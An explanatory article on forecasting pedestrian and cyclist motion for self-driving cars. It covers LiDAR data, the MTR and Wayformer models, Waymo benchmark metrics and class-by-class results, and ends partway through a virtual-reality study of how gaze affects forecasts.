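# Forecasting Pedestrians and Cyclists for Self-Driving Vehicles, and What LiDAR Contributes

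## The forecasting task, its inputs and its scores

Motion forecasting is the part of a self-driving system that predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. A car at city speed needs a second or more to stop, so it has to predict that a pedestrian will enter its lane and start braking before they do. The people with the most at stake are vulnerable road users, those without a vehicle body around them, mainly pedestrians and cyclists. Lanes constrain pedestrians less than they constrain cars. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, add that a forecaster has to infer some influences on a pedestrian's movement, such as private goals and social norms, because it cannot observe them directly.

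A human driver predicts what a pedestrian or cyclist will do partly from body cues, such as a turned head or a foot already off the curb. Most published forecasting models lack these cues because they represent each person as a moving box. LiDAR, a laser sensor that Waymo's robotaxis carry, measures the body's shape in three dimensions, and several research groups have tried to use that shape to improve forecasts.

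Suppose a woman is walking along a sidewalk toward a crosswalk at 1.25 meters per second, and a self-driving car is 30 meters away. The car's sensors record her repeatedly. On Waymo's vehicles, these sensors include LiDAR, radar, cameras and external microphones (Waymo, 2024). A detector locates her in each recording and draws an upright 3D bounding box around her, with a position, size and heading. A tracker links her boxes over time into a sequence called her track. The forecaster takes her track, the tracks of everyone nearby and a map, and predicts several paths she might follow, each with a probability. The planner computes a path and speed that keep the car clear of her likely positions, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. *LiMTR* (Oerlemans, Grooten and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sequence as perception, prediction, planning and control.

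Companies divide this chain differently. Abdel Madjid and colleagues report that Waymo used separate modules, the trucking company Aurora detected and forecast in one step, and Tesla used a single network to go from video to forecast, though they caution that outsiders can hardly tell which algorithms run on the road. Waymo's design has since changed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and outputs both detected objects and embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers that can carry details that a box does not record. In Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), a single decoder produces the forecasts for other road users and the car's own driving actions. A deployed vehicle may therefore already forecast from more than boxes, but public research mostly does not because the large public datasets were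 built around boxes.

### What a LiDAR point records and what a box keeps

A LiDAR emits a short pulse of laser light in a known direction and times the echo. The light covers the distance twice, so

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $\Delta t$ the delay. For the woman 30 meters away, the echo arrives after about 200 nanoseconds. Distance and direction together fix one point in space, and a full sweep of pulses gives a point cloud.

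Chen, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *WOMD-LiDAR*, describe how Waymo stores the sweeps of the five LiDARs on its cars. Each sweep becomes a grid with one cell per pulse direction: 64 rows by 2,650 columns for the sensor on the roof, 116 by 150 for each of the other four. If the roof sensor's columns span a full circle, neighboring pulses land about 7 centimeters apart at 30 meters, and a person half a meter wide gets roughly seven columns. For each pulse the format keeps up to two echoes, which matters when a beam clips a shoulder and carries on to the wall behind. Each echo has three measurements:

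- **Range**, the distance from the sensor to the point.
- **Intensity**, the strength of the returning pulse, which depends partly on how reflective the surface is.
- **Elongation**, the amount by which the returning pulse is longer than its normal width.

The grid also stores where the car was and which way it faced when it captured each point, since the car moves during a sweep.

The bounding box replaces all of this with seven numbers: three for the center, three for the size and one for the heading. The tracker adds a velocity. If the woman turns her head to look at the car, the box does not change. If she shifts her weight to step off the curb, the box may move by a few centimeters, which is hard to tell from measurement noise. Chen and colleagues point out that boxes hide posture and gaze direction. They also object that the classes are coarse, so a person on a scooter has to be labeled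 as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle. Their last objection is that a forecaster given only boxes has no information about a person the detector has not yet confirmed, for instance just after she steps out from behind a van.

A good argument for boxes is that they leave much less data to process. A scene can hold more than 64 road users, and a box describes each person with seven numbers per time step instead of hundreds of points.

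### Inside a transformer forecaster

Much of the LiDAR work builds on two forecasters, Wayformer from Waymo and MTR (Motion Transformer) from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. MTR won Waymo's public forecasting challenge in 2022, and *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025) lists successors to MTR as the winners in the next two years. Both forecasters are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They turn tracks and map lines into vectors, use attention to relate the vectors to one another, and decode the result into paths.

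MTR, introduced by Shi, Jiang and colleagues in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*, first shifts the scene into the frame of reference of the person whose motion it forecasts, with that person at the origin. Every track then becomes one token, a vector of 256 numbers. According to the paper's supplement, the only inputs describing a road user at each time step are position, object size, heading, velocity and class. A small network processes each time step separately, and the token keeps the largest value each feature reaches over the track. The same kind of encoder processes lane lines, crosswalks and other map elements as polylines, which are chains of up to 20 points covering about 10 meters. MTR keeps the 768 nearest polylines.

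Attention then updates each token with a weighted average of the others. From every token $i$ the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all vectors of length $d$, and the new content is

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$. After a few layers, the woman's token holds information about the crosswalk ahead of her and the car slowing down beside it. MTR restricts the sum to each token's 16 nearest neighbors. Attention across the whole scene ran out of GPU memory at 768 map lines, and with fewer lines it scored worse than local attention. At this stage, MTR also makes a single rough forecast for every road user and feeds it back into the tokens, so the woman's forecast can account for where the car is likely to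 go as well as where it has been.

The decoder has to produce several different futures, and a network left to itself tends to produce the most common one several times. Shi and colleagues prevent this with 64 intention points, typical end positions that they found by clustering the endpoints of real paths in the training data, with a separate set for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Each point seeds one candidate path. Over six decoder layers, each candidate collects information from the tokens, including the 128 map lines closest to its current course, and the network redraws it. The output is a mixture of Gaussian distributions. At future time step $t$, the probability density of finding her at position $o$ is

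$$P_t(o) = \sum_{k=1}^{64} p_k\, \mathcal{N}(o;\ \mu_{k,t},\ \Sigma_{k,t})$$

where the centers $\mu_{k,t}$ trace out path $k$, the matrix $\Sigma_{k,t}$ expresses its uncertainty, and $p_k$ is its probability. In training, only the candidate whose intention point lies closest to the true endpoint gets credit. The update pulls its path toward the true one and raises its probability.

MTR predicts 64 paths, but the benchmark allows only six. To reduce the number, MTR keeps the most probable path, drops every other path that ends within 2.5 meters of it, and repeats the process with the remaining paths. This is harmless for a car that will travel 80 meters, but it may not be for a pedestrian. A path that stops at the curb and one that stops two steps into the road can end within 2.5 meters of each other, in which case MTR keeps only one of them.

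Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2022) found in *Wayformer*, a simpler model, that a forecaster does not need a separate encoder for each kind of input. They convert the target's history, up to 64 nearby road users, up to 512 road segments and up to 32 traffic lights into vectors of equal length, and run a single attention encoder over the combined list. To save time, the first layer condenses the list into a smaller set, 192 vectors in their benchmark model. The decoder starts from 64 learned queries with no fixed place on the map. A final step merges the candidates into six by grouping paths with nearby endpoints and averaging each group. The single list makes a new sensor easy to add, since its data only has to be converted into more vectors, and Chen and colleagues chose Wayformer for their LiDAR experiment for this reason. Nayakanti and colleagues list the abstract input as a limitation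 because it misses "visual cues from pedestrians". The model also forecasts each road user independently, so the woman's most likely path and the car's most likely path may be incompatible.

### The Waymo Open Motion Dataset

Both models were built for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a benchmark that Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021). It holds 574 hours of traffic from six US cities. According to Waymo's documentation page, *Motion*, the dataset has 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, which Waymo cuts into overlapping windows of 91 samples at 10 Hz, with ten samples for the past, one for the present and 80 for the future. A forecaster therefore gets one second of history and must predict the next eight seconds. Each scene has up to eight road users to forecast, in three classes (vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist).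 According to Waymo's challenge page, *Motion Prediction*, an entry may contain up to six paths for each road user, each with a confidence and 16 positions half a second apart.

Ettinger and colleagues selected the scenes from a far larger archive, searching for merges, unprotected turns, close passes and encounters between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. They favored road users who change speed or direction. Pedestrians appear in 57 percent of scenes and cyclists in 16 percent. In the standard validation set, a third of the scenes require a forecast for at least one pedestrian, and a tenth for at least one cyclist. Average errors on this dataset therefore come from situations harder than typical driving, and the cyclist figures are based on the fewest scenes.

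The boxes come from LiDAR. An automatic labeling system, run offline on large computers, detects objects in each sweep, links them into tracks, and refines each box using point clouds from the whole track, including later sweeps. Ettinger and colleagues compared its vehicle boxes with human labels on five recordings and found similar accuracy, while a standard detector of the kind used on board had clearly larger errors. They report no such check for pedestrians or cyclists. In any experiment on this dataset, a forecaster "without LiDAR" still receives positions that LiDAR measured, so the experiment can only test what the point cloud adds beyond the box. These positions are also more accurate than those a car would have while driving, which could make the point cloud look less useful than it would be on the road.

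The dataset contained no sensor data until 2023, when Chen and colleagues released point clouds for its roughly 104,000 scenes. That is about a hundred times as many scenes as in nuScenes, which they describe as the only other LiDAR dataset suited to forecasting at the time. To make the data small enough to release, they published only the first second of each window, which is all that a forecaster may use as input. This removed 87.9 percent of the data, and compression reduced the remaining 20 terabytes or so to 2.3. A later release added camera data for the same second, as embeddings from a pretrained network rather than images. The one-second limit matters for posture and gaze, because if the woman looked over her shoulder two seconds before the forecast begins, neither the boxes nor the point clouds in her window include it.

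### How the scores work

Let $s_t$ be the true position of a road user at time step $t$, and $\hat{s}^{\,k}_t$ the position on forecast path $k$, with $K$ paths (at most six) and $T$ time steps up to the horizon, the point in the future at which scoring stops. The two distance scores, both in meters, are

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t - \hat{s}^{\,k}_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_{k} \lVert s_T - \hat{s}^{\,k}_T \rVert$$

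The minimum average displacement error, minADE, is the average distance between the true path and the closest forecast path. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, is the distance at the last time step only. Lower is better for both. Neither formula includes the confidences, so five wildly wrong paths don't worsen either score if the sixth is good.

Miss rate replaces distance with a yes-or-no test. Take the final displacement of each path and split it into a part $d^k_{\text{lon}}$ along the person's true heading and a part $d^k_{\text{lat}}$ across it. A path matches if both parts are within tolerance, and the miss rate is the share of the $N$ road users for whom no path matches:

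$$\text{match}_k:\ |d^k_{\text{lon}}| < \lambda_{\text{lon}} \ \text{and}\ |d^k_{\text{lat}}| < \lambda_{\text{lat}}, \qquad \text{MR} = \frac{\#\{\text{road users with no matching path}\}}{N}$$

The tolerances grow with the horizon and with the road user's initial speed $v$. Waymo multiplies them by 0.5 below 1.4 meters per second, by 1 above 11, and by a factor that rises linearly in between. With the base values from Ettinger and colleagues, that gives:

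| Horizon | Above 11 m/s (across / along) | Below 1.4 m/s (across / along) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 m / 2 m | 0.5 m / 1 m |
| 5 s | 1.8 m / 3.6 m | 0.9 m / 1.8 m |
| 8 s | 3 m / 6 m | 1.5 m / 3 m |

The last column applies to most pedestrians, and its tolerance at 8 seconds is generous. A forecast that leaves the woman on the curb counts as correct even if she is standing a meter into the road. The challenge page and the 2021 paper also orient the rectangle differently. The challenge page aligns it with the true heading at the moment of scoring, while the paper uses the heading at the start of the forecast. For someone who turns off the sidewalk onto a crosswalk, this difference swaps the directions of the rectangle's long and short sides.

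Mean average precision (mAP) brings in the confidences. Waymo sorts road users into eight buckets by the shape of their true path (stationary, straight, left turn and so on). Within a bucket it ranks all forecast paths of all road users by confidence and goes down the list. The most confident matching path of each road user is a true positive (TP). Every other path is a false positive (FP), including any further path that also matches. At each position in the list,

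$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{N_b}$$

where $N_b$ is the number of road users in bucket $b$. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, with the precision at each recall level $r$ replaced by the best value at that level or beyond, and mAP is the mean over buckets:

$$AP_b = \int_0^1 \max_{r' \ge r} \text{precision}(r')\, dr, \qquad \text{mAP} = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{b=1}^{8} AP_b$$

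Soft mAP uses the same formula as mAP, except that it ignores extra matching paths, which mAP counts as false positives. Waymo has ranked challenge entries by soft mAP since 2023, averaged over the three classes and over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds.

A small example shows how much the scores can diverge. The woman and a man behind her both walk 10 meters straight ahead in 8 seconds. Forecasters A and B return the same two paths for each person. One path runs straight, always half a meter to the side of the true path. The other turns across the road and ends far outside the tolerance. A and B differ only in their confidences. A gives the straight path 0.9 for her and 0.8 for him, and the crossing path 0.1 for her and 0.2 for him. B swaps each person's two values.

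| Rank | A: path (confidence) | Precision | Recall | B: path (confidence) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | her straight path (0.9), match | 1 | 0.5 | her crossing path (0.9), no match | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | his straight path (0.8), match | 1 | 1 | his crossing path (0.8), no match | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | his crossing path (0.2), no match | 0.67 | 1 | his straight path (0.2), match | 0.33 | 0.5 |
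| 4 | her crossing path (0.1), no match | 0.5 | 1 | her straight path (0.1), match | 0.5 | 1 |

Both forecasters have a minADE and a minFDE of 0.5 meters and a miss rate of zero. With this single bucket, A has an mAP of 1 and B an mAP of 0.5. A planner that relied on B would brake for two people who never leave the sidewalk. If her crossing path in A were replaced with a second straight one, 0.6 meters off and at confidence 0.85, this surplus match would lower A's mAP to 0.83 but leave its soft mAP at 1.

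A similar effect occurs with real models. Shi and colleagues also trained a variant of MTR that outputs six paths directly, with no pruning. On the validation set, its minADE was better than the original's (0.516 meters against 0.605), but its mAP was much worse (0.325 against 0.416). When Ettinger and colleagues increased the number of paths a simple forecaster could output, minADE kept improving, while mAP peaked at three paths for the shorter horizons and at six for 8 seconds. They present mAP as a test of whether confidences are well calibrated, which slightly overstates what it measures. mAP depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every one of them leaves it unchanged. It therefore can't be used to check whether a confidence of 0.9 means nine times out of ten, which matters if a planner relies on those probabilities.

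*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) traces the conflict to what each score rewards. Distance scores improve when a forecaster bunches its six paths around the likeliest outcome, because one of them will then land very close. mAP and miss rate improve when it spreads the paths out, because a second path inside the same tolerance window adds nothing to the score. Developers tune their training to one kind of score or the other, so a gap between two published models can reflect the choice of training target as much as forecasting skill. An ablation largely avoids this problem because it changes one input and holds the architecture and training target fixed. To remove the problem, the paper proposes training a model only to assign high probability to what actually happened, then drawing samples from its predicted distribution and choosing the six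 paths separately for each score. With this procedure, a single trained model reached the best results on every metric of the Waymo benchmark.

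## Benchmark scores for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles

Pedestrians have the lowest errors on the most common forecasting score, but they also cover less ground than cyclists and vehicles, so even a bad forecast tends to be off by less. When Chen and colleagues trained Wayformer without LiDAR in 2023, the closest of its predicted paths over 8 seconds was off by an average of 0.54 meters for pedestrians, 1.08 for cyclists and 1.10 for vehicles. Predicting that everyone will stand still for 8 seconds would give an average error of 5.6 meters for a person walking at 1.4 meters per second, and 40 meters for a car moving at 10 meters per second.

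Whether pedestrians are harder to predict than vehicles therefore depends on what the errors are compared with. The table below compares Wayformer's errors with two quantities. The first is the distance a road user covers in 8 seconds, based on assumed speeds for typical city traffic rather than speeds measured in the dataset. The second is the error of a constant-velocity baseline, which assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. Ettinger and colleagues ran this baseline on the same validation set.

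| | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer minADE | 0.54 m | 1.08 m | 1.10 m |
| Assumed speed | 1.4 m/s | 4.5 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Distance in 8 s | 11.2 m | 36 m | 80 m |
| minADE as share of distance | 4.8% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Constant-velocity error | 1.55 m | 4.17 m | 11.0 m |
| minADE as share of constant-velocity error | 35% | 26% | 10% |
| Wayformer miss rate | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
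| Wayformer mAP | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Relative to distance, the pedestrian error is more than three times the vehicle error. The assumed 10 meters per second may be too fast for a dataset full of turns and traffic lights, but the average vehicle speed would have to drop below 2.9 meters per second before vehicles did as badly as pedestrians. The constant-velocity comparison needs no assumed speeds and gives the same order. Wayformer removes nine tenths of the baseline's error for vehicles and only about two thirds for pedestrians. (It gets six tries and the baseline gets one, so all three reductions look better than they should.)

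Cyclists have the worst miss rate and mAP. Each class does worst on at least one measure, but vehicles do so only when error is measured in raw meters, and only by 2 centimeters.

### What the scoring rules do to the ranking

The error Waymo allows in a matching forecast increases with speed, but much more slowly than speed does. At the speeds assumed above, a forecast 8 seconds ahead can be off along the direction of travel by 3 meters for the pedestrian, 4 for the cyclist and 5.7 for the car. These errors are 27, 11 and 7 percent of the distance each travels in that time. If Waymo allowed pedestrians the same 7 percent as cars, the limit would be 0.8 meters, and the pedestrian miss rate would surely be higher than 0.11.

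Allowing six forecast paths also helps more when predicting people who move slowly. Someone walking at 1.4 meters per second can reach any point within 11.2 meters in 8 seconds, a circle of about 394 square meters. Each path has a tolerance rectangle of 3 by 6 meters, so six well-spread paths can cover 27 percent of that circle. For the car, six rectangles cover about 2 percent of the equivalent circle, although the car could never reach most of it.

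In meters, the best-of-six rule works the other way and flatters vehicles most. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026), in *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, report class-by-class scores for three recent forecasters on Argoverse 2, a public benchmark with a horizon of 6 seconds. They score each forecaster on the best of its six paths and also on its top-ranked path alone. Their scores add a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ to the distance in meters, where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the scored path, so the penalty is never more than 1. These are the results for QCNet, one of the three forecasters:

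| | Best of six, average error | Top path, average error | Top path, final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| Cyclists | 1.26 | 1.71 | 3.50 |
| Vehicles | 1.26 | 2.14 | 4.90 |
| Motorcyclists | 1.37 | 2.30 | 5.26 |
| Buses | 1.41 | 2.30 | 4.73 |

Cyclists and vehicles have the same error on the best of six predicted paths, but cyclists have a clearly lower error on the top-ranked path. Even if the penalty were always at its maximum, QCNet's top-ranked path would end an average of 3.9 meters from the true endpoint for vehicles, 2.5 for cyclists and 0.9 for pedestrians.

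Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Mode-as-Sequence* that many industrial systems pass at most three predicted paths to the planner. When they trained QCNet to output three paths instead of six, its miss rate on Waymo's validation set rose from 0.125 to 0.201. The same change raised the miss rate of their own model, ModeSeq, from 0.121 to 0.197. These rates combine all classes, so it is unclear whether the increase was largest for pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles.

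None of these scores separately measures how well a forecaster distinguishes a pedestrian who will stop at the curb from one who will keep going, which is the distinction that matters most when a car approaches a crosswalk. mAP puts both pedestrians in the same bucket if they followed a straight path. Because most people keep doing what they were doing, a forecaster could score well on average and still be poor at telling the two apart.

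### Why people on foot are hard to forecast

A pedestrian can stop or turn within a step, so one second from now they could be in the same place or about a meter away in almost any direction. A car traveling at 10 meters per second that brakes or accelerates firmly, at 3 meters per second squared, will be between 8.5 and 11.5 meters further on after one second, and swerving at the same acceleration would move it 1.5 meters sideways. The uncertainty in the car's position is therefore 15 percent of the distance it covers, while the uncertainty in the pedestrian's position is about as large as the distance they cover.

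Lanes also limit where a car can go. Ettinger and colleagues started with a simple neural network that used only a road user's own recent track, then added a map, traffic signals and a module for interactions between road users. The map alone cut the 8-second error by 41 percent for vehicles, 27 percent for cyclists and 10 percent for pedestrians. With all three additions, the reductions were 49, 32 and 14 percent. The interaction module alone left the pedestrian error essentially unchanged (0.73 meters before, 0.74 after) but lowered the pedestrian miss rate from 0.22 to 0.18.

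These results may mean that pedestrians move with few visible constraints. They could also mean that the map encoding, which was designed around lanes, poorly represents what guides people on foot, such as a shop door or a gap between parked cars. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Boekema, Martens and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Class Trajectory Prediction in Urban Traffic Using the View-of-Delft Prediction Dataset*, found a similar pattern in the old center of Delft, where cars, bicycles and pedestrians share narrow streets and bridges. They compared two learned forecasters with a Kalman filter, which here is a constant-velocity forecast that allows for noise. Over 3 seconds, the filter did relatively well for vehicles, which mostly drove straight within their lanes. For pedestrians and cyclists, it was clearly worse than PGP, the better learned model. Errors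 in meters were again smallest for pedestrians and largest for vehicles, with cyclists in between, which Boekema and colleagues attributed to speed.

In Waymo's data, by contrast, constant velocity fails worst for vehicles. This difference may come from Waymo's longer horizon, which is 8 seconds rather than 3, and from its choice of road users. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately favored those who change speed or direction, and how predictable a class looks depends partly on which of its members a dataset includes.

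In one Delft scene, a pedestrian walked at right angles to the lanes and passed between a vehicle and another pedestrian. PGP predicted that this person would walk into the vehicle. In another scene, a cyclist turned left at the last minute, and PGP did not predict the turn. Boekema and colleagues point out that pedestrians and cyclists can cross lanes or travel against the direction of traffic, and suggest that forecasters may need to treat the map differently for them.

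### Why bicycles are a separate problem

A bicycle is fast like a vehicle, and it can't move sideways or turn on the spot. In the standard model of its motion, it travels in the direction it faces, and that direction changes at a rate of

$$\omega = \frac{v \tan\delta}{L}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\delta$ the steering angle and $L$ its length, roughly the distance between the axles. The formula shows why bicycles are so agile. With $L$ at 1 meter and the handlebars turned by 10 degrees, a cyclist at 4.5 meters per second changes heading by about 45 degrees in a second. A car with 2.8 meters between its axles, at the same speed and steering angle, manages 16 degrees.

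Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2025), in *Great GATsBi*, argue that most earlier models treated cyclists like pedestrians and neglected these physics. Cyclists follow, change lanes and overtake as drivers do, but lane markings constrain them less, and they change direction suddenly as pedestrians do. The model that Riehl and colleagues built, GATsBi, has a part for each side of this behavior:

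- **The physics part** makes four simple forecasts, assuming constant velocity, constant acceleration, the steering model above, and the same model with a Kalman filter to handle noise. Small recurrent networks encode the four results.
- **The social part** looks at up to five other cyclists within 20 meters. It uses their past tracks and also a guess at their next few seconds, made by assuming that they hold their velocity. Moments further from the present get exponentially less weight, and an attention network decides which neighbors matter.

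A final network merges both parts into a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Riehl and colleagues average the mixture into a single path for scoring, so they report plain average errors rather than the error of the best of six paths.

The data came from drone footage of more than 25 volunteers cycling around a small circular track, 6 to 22 at a time. GATsBi forecast from 4 seconds of history, four times what Waymo's benchmark provides. Its average error over the next second was 0.07 meters, compared with 0.11 for a constant-velocity model. Over 4 seconds its error was 0.75 meters, compared with 0.94 for constant velocity and 0.81 and 0.82 for Social-BiGAT and SocialLSTM, two models designed for pedestrians.

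GATsBi's gain over constant velocity is modest, about 20 percent at 4 seconds. Its gain over the pedestrian models is less certain, because its error varied by about 0.1 meters between data splits. SocialLSTM matched its final-position error at 4 seconds (2.38 meters each). Removing GATsBi's prediction of the neighbors' next moves raised its average error at 4 seconds only from 0.75 to 0.77 meters, and slightly improved the forecast at 1 second.

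The track had no junctions, cars or curbs. GATsBi measured positions along the track, so following the circle counted as going straight. This design isolates how cyclists react to one another, but it leaves out the hard part of forecasting cyclists in a city. Riehl and colleagues say that most fatal bicycle accidents happen at intersections and with larger vehicles such as trucks, and that future models should include the road layout.

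### Fewer examples and coarse classes

Training data for forecasting models also contains fewer pedestrians and far fewer cyclists than vehicles. The imbalance is greatest in the most important interactions. In the part of Waymo's validation data that Ettinger and colleagues reserved for interacting pairs, 77.5 percent of pairs are two vehicles, 14.9 percent are a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6 percent are a vehicle and a cyclist. According to Boekema and colleagues, two older benchmarks, nuScenes and Argoverse 1, do not test forecasts for pedestrians or cyclists.

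Unlike the vehicle-heavy nuScenes, the Delft dataset has mostly pedestrians and cyclists to forecast, with 934 pedestrians, 347 cyclists and 569 vehicles. When tested in Delft, PGP trained only on nuScenes had an error about 23 times as large as PGP trained on Delft. A ratio that large suggests that the model broke down on unfamiliar input, rather than that it was just weak on pedestrians. Training on nuScenes first and then on Delft gave an error 32 percent lower than training on Delft alone, so vehicle-heavy data is still useful as a starting point. The streets, the country and the mix of road users all differ between the two datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the shortage of pedestrians and cyclists in nuScenes.

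The imbalance can also come from a model's design. *Recall to Predict* (2026) describes a forecaster that builds its predictions from a bank of typical movements. Vehicle movements dominate the bank, so it represents pedestrians and cyclists only coarsely.

Waymo's three classes make forecasting even harder for people who fit none of them. Someone on an electric scooter moves at a cyclist's speed, often on the sidewalk, and a wheelchair user keeps to pedestrian spaces but can't sidestep. The label directly affects the forecast in a model like MTR, which uses different intention points for each class. If a scooter rider is labeled a pedestrian, MTR bases its candidate paths on places where walkers end up, most of which are far too close. Later layers can correct these paths, but they have a worse starting point.

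Argoverse 2 scores motorcyclists separately, which gives some idea of what a coarser label can hide. On the best-of-six average, all three forecasters that Kohaut and colleagues tested did worse on motorcyclists than on cyclists or vehicles. If cyclist and vehicle were the only labels, motorcyclists would be counted in one of those larger classes and their worse scores would not be visible.

### Scores since 2022

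Waymo's public leaderboard provides the closest to a like-for-like comparison over time. Zhou and colleagues published the class-by-class scores of ModeSeq, which won the LiDAR-free track of Waymo's 2024 challenge. The scores for MTR, the 2022 winner, come from Wizwand's *Marginal Motion Prediction on Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD) Motion Leaderboard v1.1*, a third-party list that gives class scores without labeling them. Three of its rows match ModeSeq's published scores, and three others average exactly to MTR's overall minADE of 0.605 meters, so the MTR column below is a fairly safe inference. All scores are averages over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds, which makes them lower than Wayformer's 8-second errors above.

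| | MTR (2022) | ModeSeq (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| minADE, pedestrians | 0.349 m | 0.341 m |
| minADE, cyclists | 0.702 m | 0.685 m |
| minADE, vehicles | 0.764 m | 0.678 m |
| Miss rate, pedestrians | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| Miss rate, cyclists | 0.179 | 0.171 |
| Miss rate, vehicles | 0.151 | 0.113 |
| mAP, pedestrians | 0.433 | 0.471 |
| mAP, cyclists | 0.356 | 0.419 |
| mAP, vehicles | 0.449 | 0.510 |

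Accuracy improved mostly for vehicles. Their minADE fell by 11 percent and their miss rate by a quarter, while minADE for pedestrians and cyclists fell by about 2 percent each. On mAP, cyclists gained slightly more than vehicles but still scored 0.09 lower. Part of the overall improvement comes from the ModeSeq entry combining several trained models, while MTR's entry is a single model. This difference shouldn't much affect the gap between classes within each entry.

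The list has six more rows, which appear to belong to two other models, one of them IMPACT, a forecaster from April 2025. Judging by the size of the errors, both models reach an mAP of 0.48 to 0.49 for vehicles and for pedestrians, and 0.41 for cyclists. By that measure, pedestrian scores have caught up with vehicle scores, while cyclist scores are 0.06 to 0.08 lower. The cyclist gap has narrowed a little at best, partly because these models score lower than ModeSeq on vehicles. Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

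The overlap rate, the share of road users whose top-ranked predicted path would take their bounding box through someone else's, has fallen for vehicles and cyclists but not for pedestrians. In 2021 a simple network that ignored other road users had rates of 28 percent for vehicles, 22 percent for cyclists and 23 percent for pedestrians. ModeSeq's rates are 5, 7 and 26 percent. Some overlap is harmless, since the boxes of people walking side by side may touch. The older figures also cover the full 8 seconds, which exaggerates the improvement for vehicles and cyclists. Still, forecasting models seem to have become better at predicting vehicle paths that don't collide, but not at doing the same for pedestrians in crowds.

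The gap is widest when a model has to forecast two interacting road users together. Under the rules on Waymo's *interaction prediction* page, a joint forecast counts as a match only if it is close enough for everyone in the group. Zhou and colleagues won this challenge in 2025 with a faster version of ModeSeq, which reached an mAP of 0.41 for vehicles, 0.30 for pedestrians and 0.18 for cyclists. It missed 28 percent of vehicle cases, 36 percent of pedestrian cases and 49 percent of cyclist cases. If the test set resembles the validation set, nearly every pedestrian or cyclist in it is paired with a vehicle, so some of the pedestrian and cyclist misses are errors in forecasting the vehicle. The cyclist score also depends on the smallest group of pairs, and the published results have no error bars.

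## Behavioural experiments on gaze, head direction and posture

A turned head or a glance can improve a forecast only if it reveals something that the person's past movement does not. Street recordings are a poor test of this because they lack eye tracking and contain few of the riskiest encounters. Kalatian and Farooq (2021), in *A context-aware pedestrian trajectory prediction framework for automated vehicles*, searched PIE, six hours of driving video from Toronto, for people crossing mid-block without a signal, and found 47. Their virtual-reality experiment with 180 volunteers produced 3,276 crossings, and their forecasts improved when they added head direction and the distance to the approaching vehicle. A good virtual-reality headset can also track gaze to within about a degree.

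### A virtual-reality test of gaze

Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, had 51 volunteers cross a virtual shopping street modeled on Delft, with no signals, crosswalks or lane markings. The volunteers wore headsets and walked across a real room toward a marked goal while a virtual automated shuttle approached at 15 kilometers per hour from 17.3 meters away, or about 4 seconds.

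The experiment varied four factors: whether the shuttle yielded, whether a display on its front showed this, whether one shuttle came or two (3 or 5 seconds apart), and the angle between the person's and the shuttle's directions of travel. The shuttle came from behind the person's shoulder at 45 degrees, from the side at 90, and from diagonally ahead at 135. Each volunteer did 12 trials, and 537 of the 612 trials were usable.

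The forecaster used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence step by step and update a summary of it as they go. One LSTM summarized the person's positions and speeds over the last 2 seconds, a second summarized their distance to the shuttles, and a third their gaze or head direction. Further layers combined the summaries to predict a Gaussian distribution for the person's position at each of the next 40 time steps, covering 2 seconds. The baseline had no gaze or head input. Some versions also received the four experimental factors, which Li and colleagues call situational context. No volunteer appeared in both the training and test data.

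Li and colleagues encoded gaze and head direction in three ways: as an angle fixed to the street, as an angle relative to the direction of walking, and as a point on a circle, $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$. The circle avoids a problem with angles, which is that 359 degrees and 1 degree are far apart as numbers but nearly the same direction. They also tried replacing the direction with labels for what the person was looking at. The most detailed label distinguished the first shuttle, the second shuttle, the goal and everything else. These are the final displacement errors (FDE) for a single forecast, using the best encoding of each kind:

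| Added to the baseline | FDE at 2 s | Gain | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.90 cm | | |
| Label for the object of gaze | 23.29 cm | 0.61 cm | 2.56 |
| Head direction, relative to walking | 23.19 cm | 0.71 cm | 2.96 |
| Gaze direction, as a point on a circle | 22.95 cm | 0.95 cm | 3.95 |
| Context | 22.66 cm | 1.24 cm | 5.17 |
| Gaze direction, relative to walking, and context | 21.88 cm | 2.02 cm | 8.47 |

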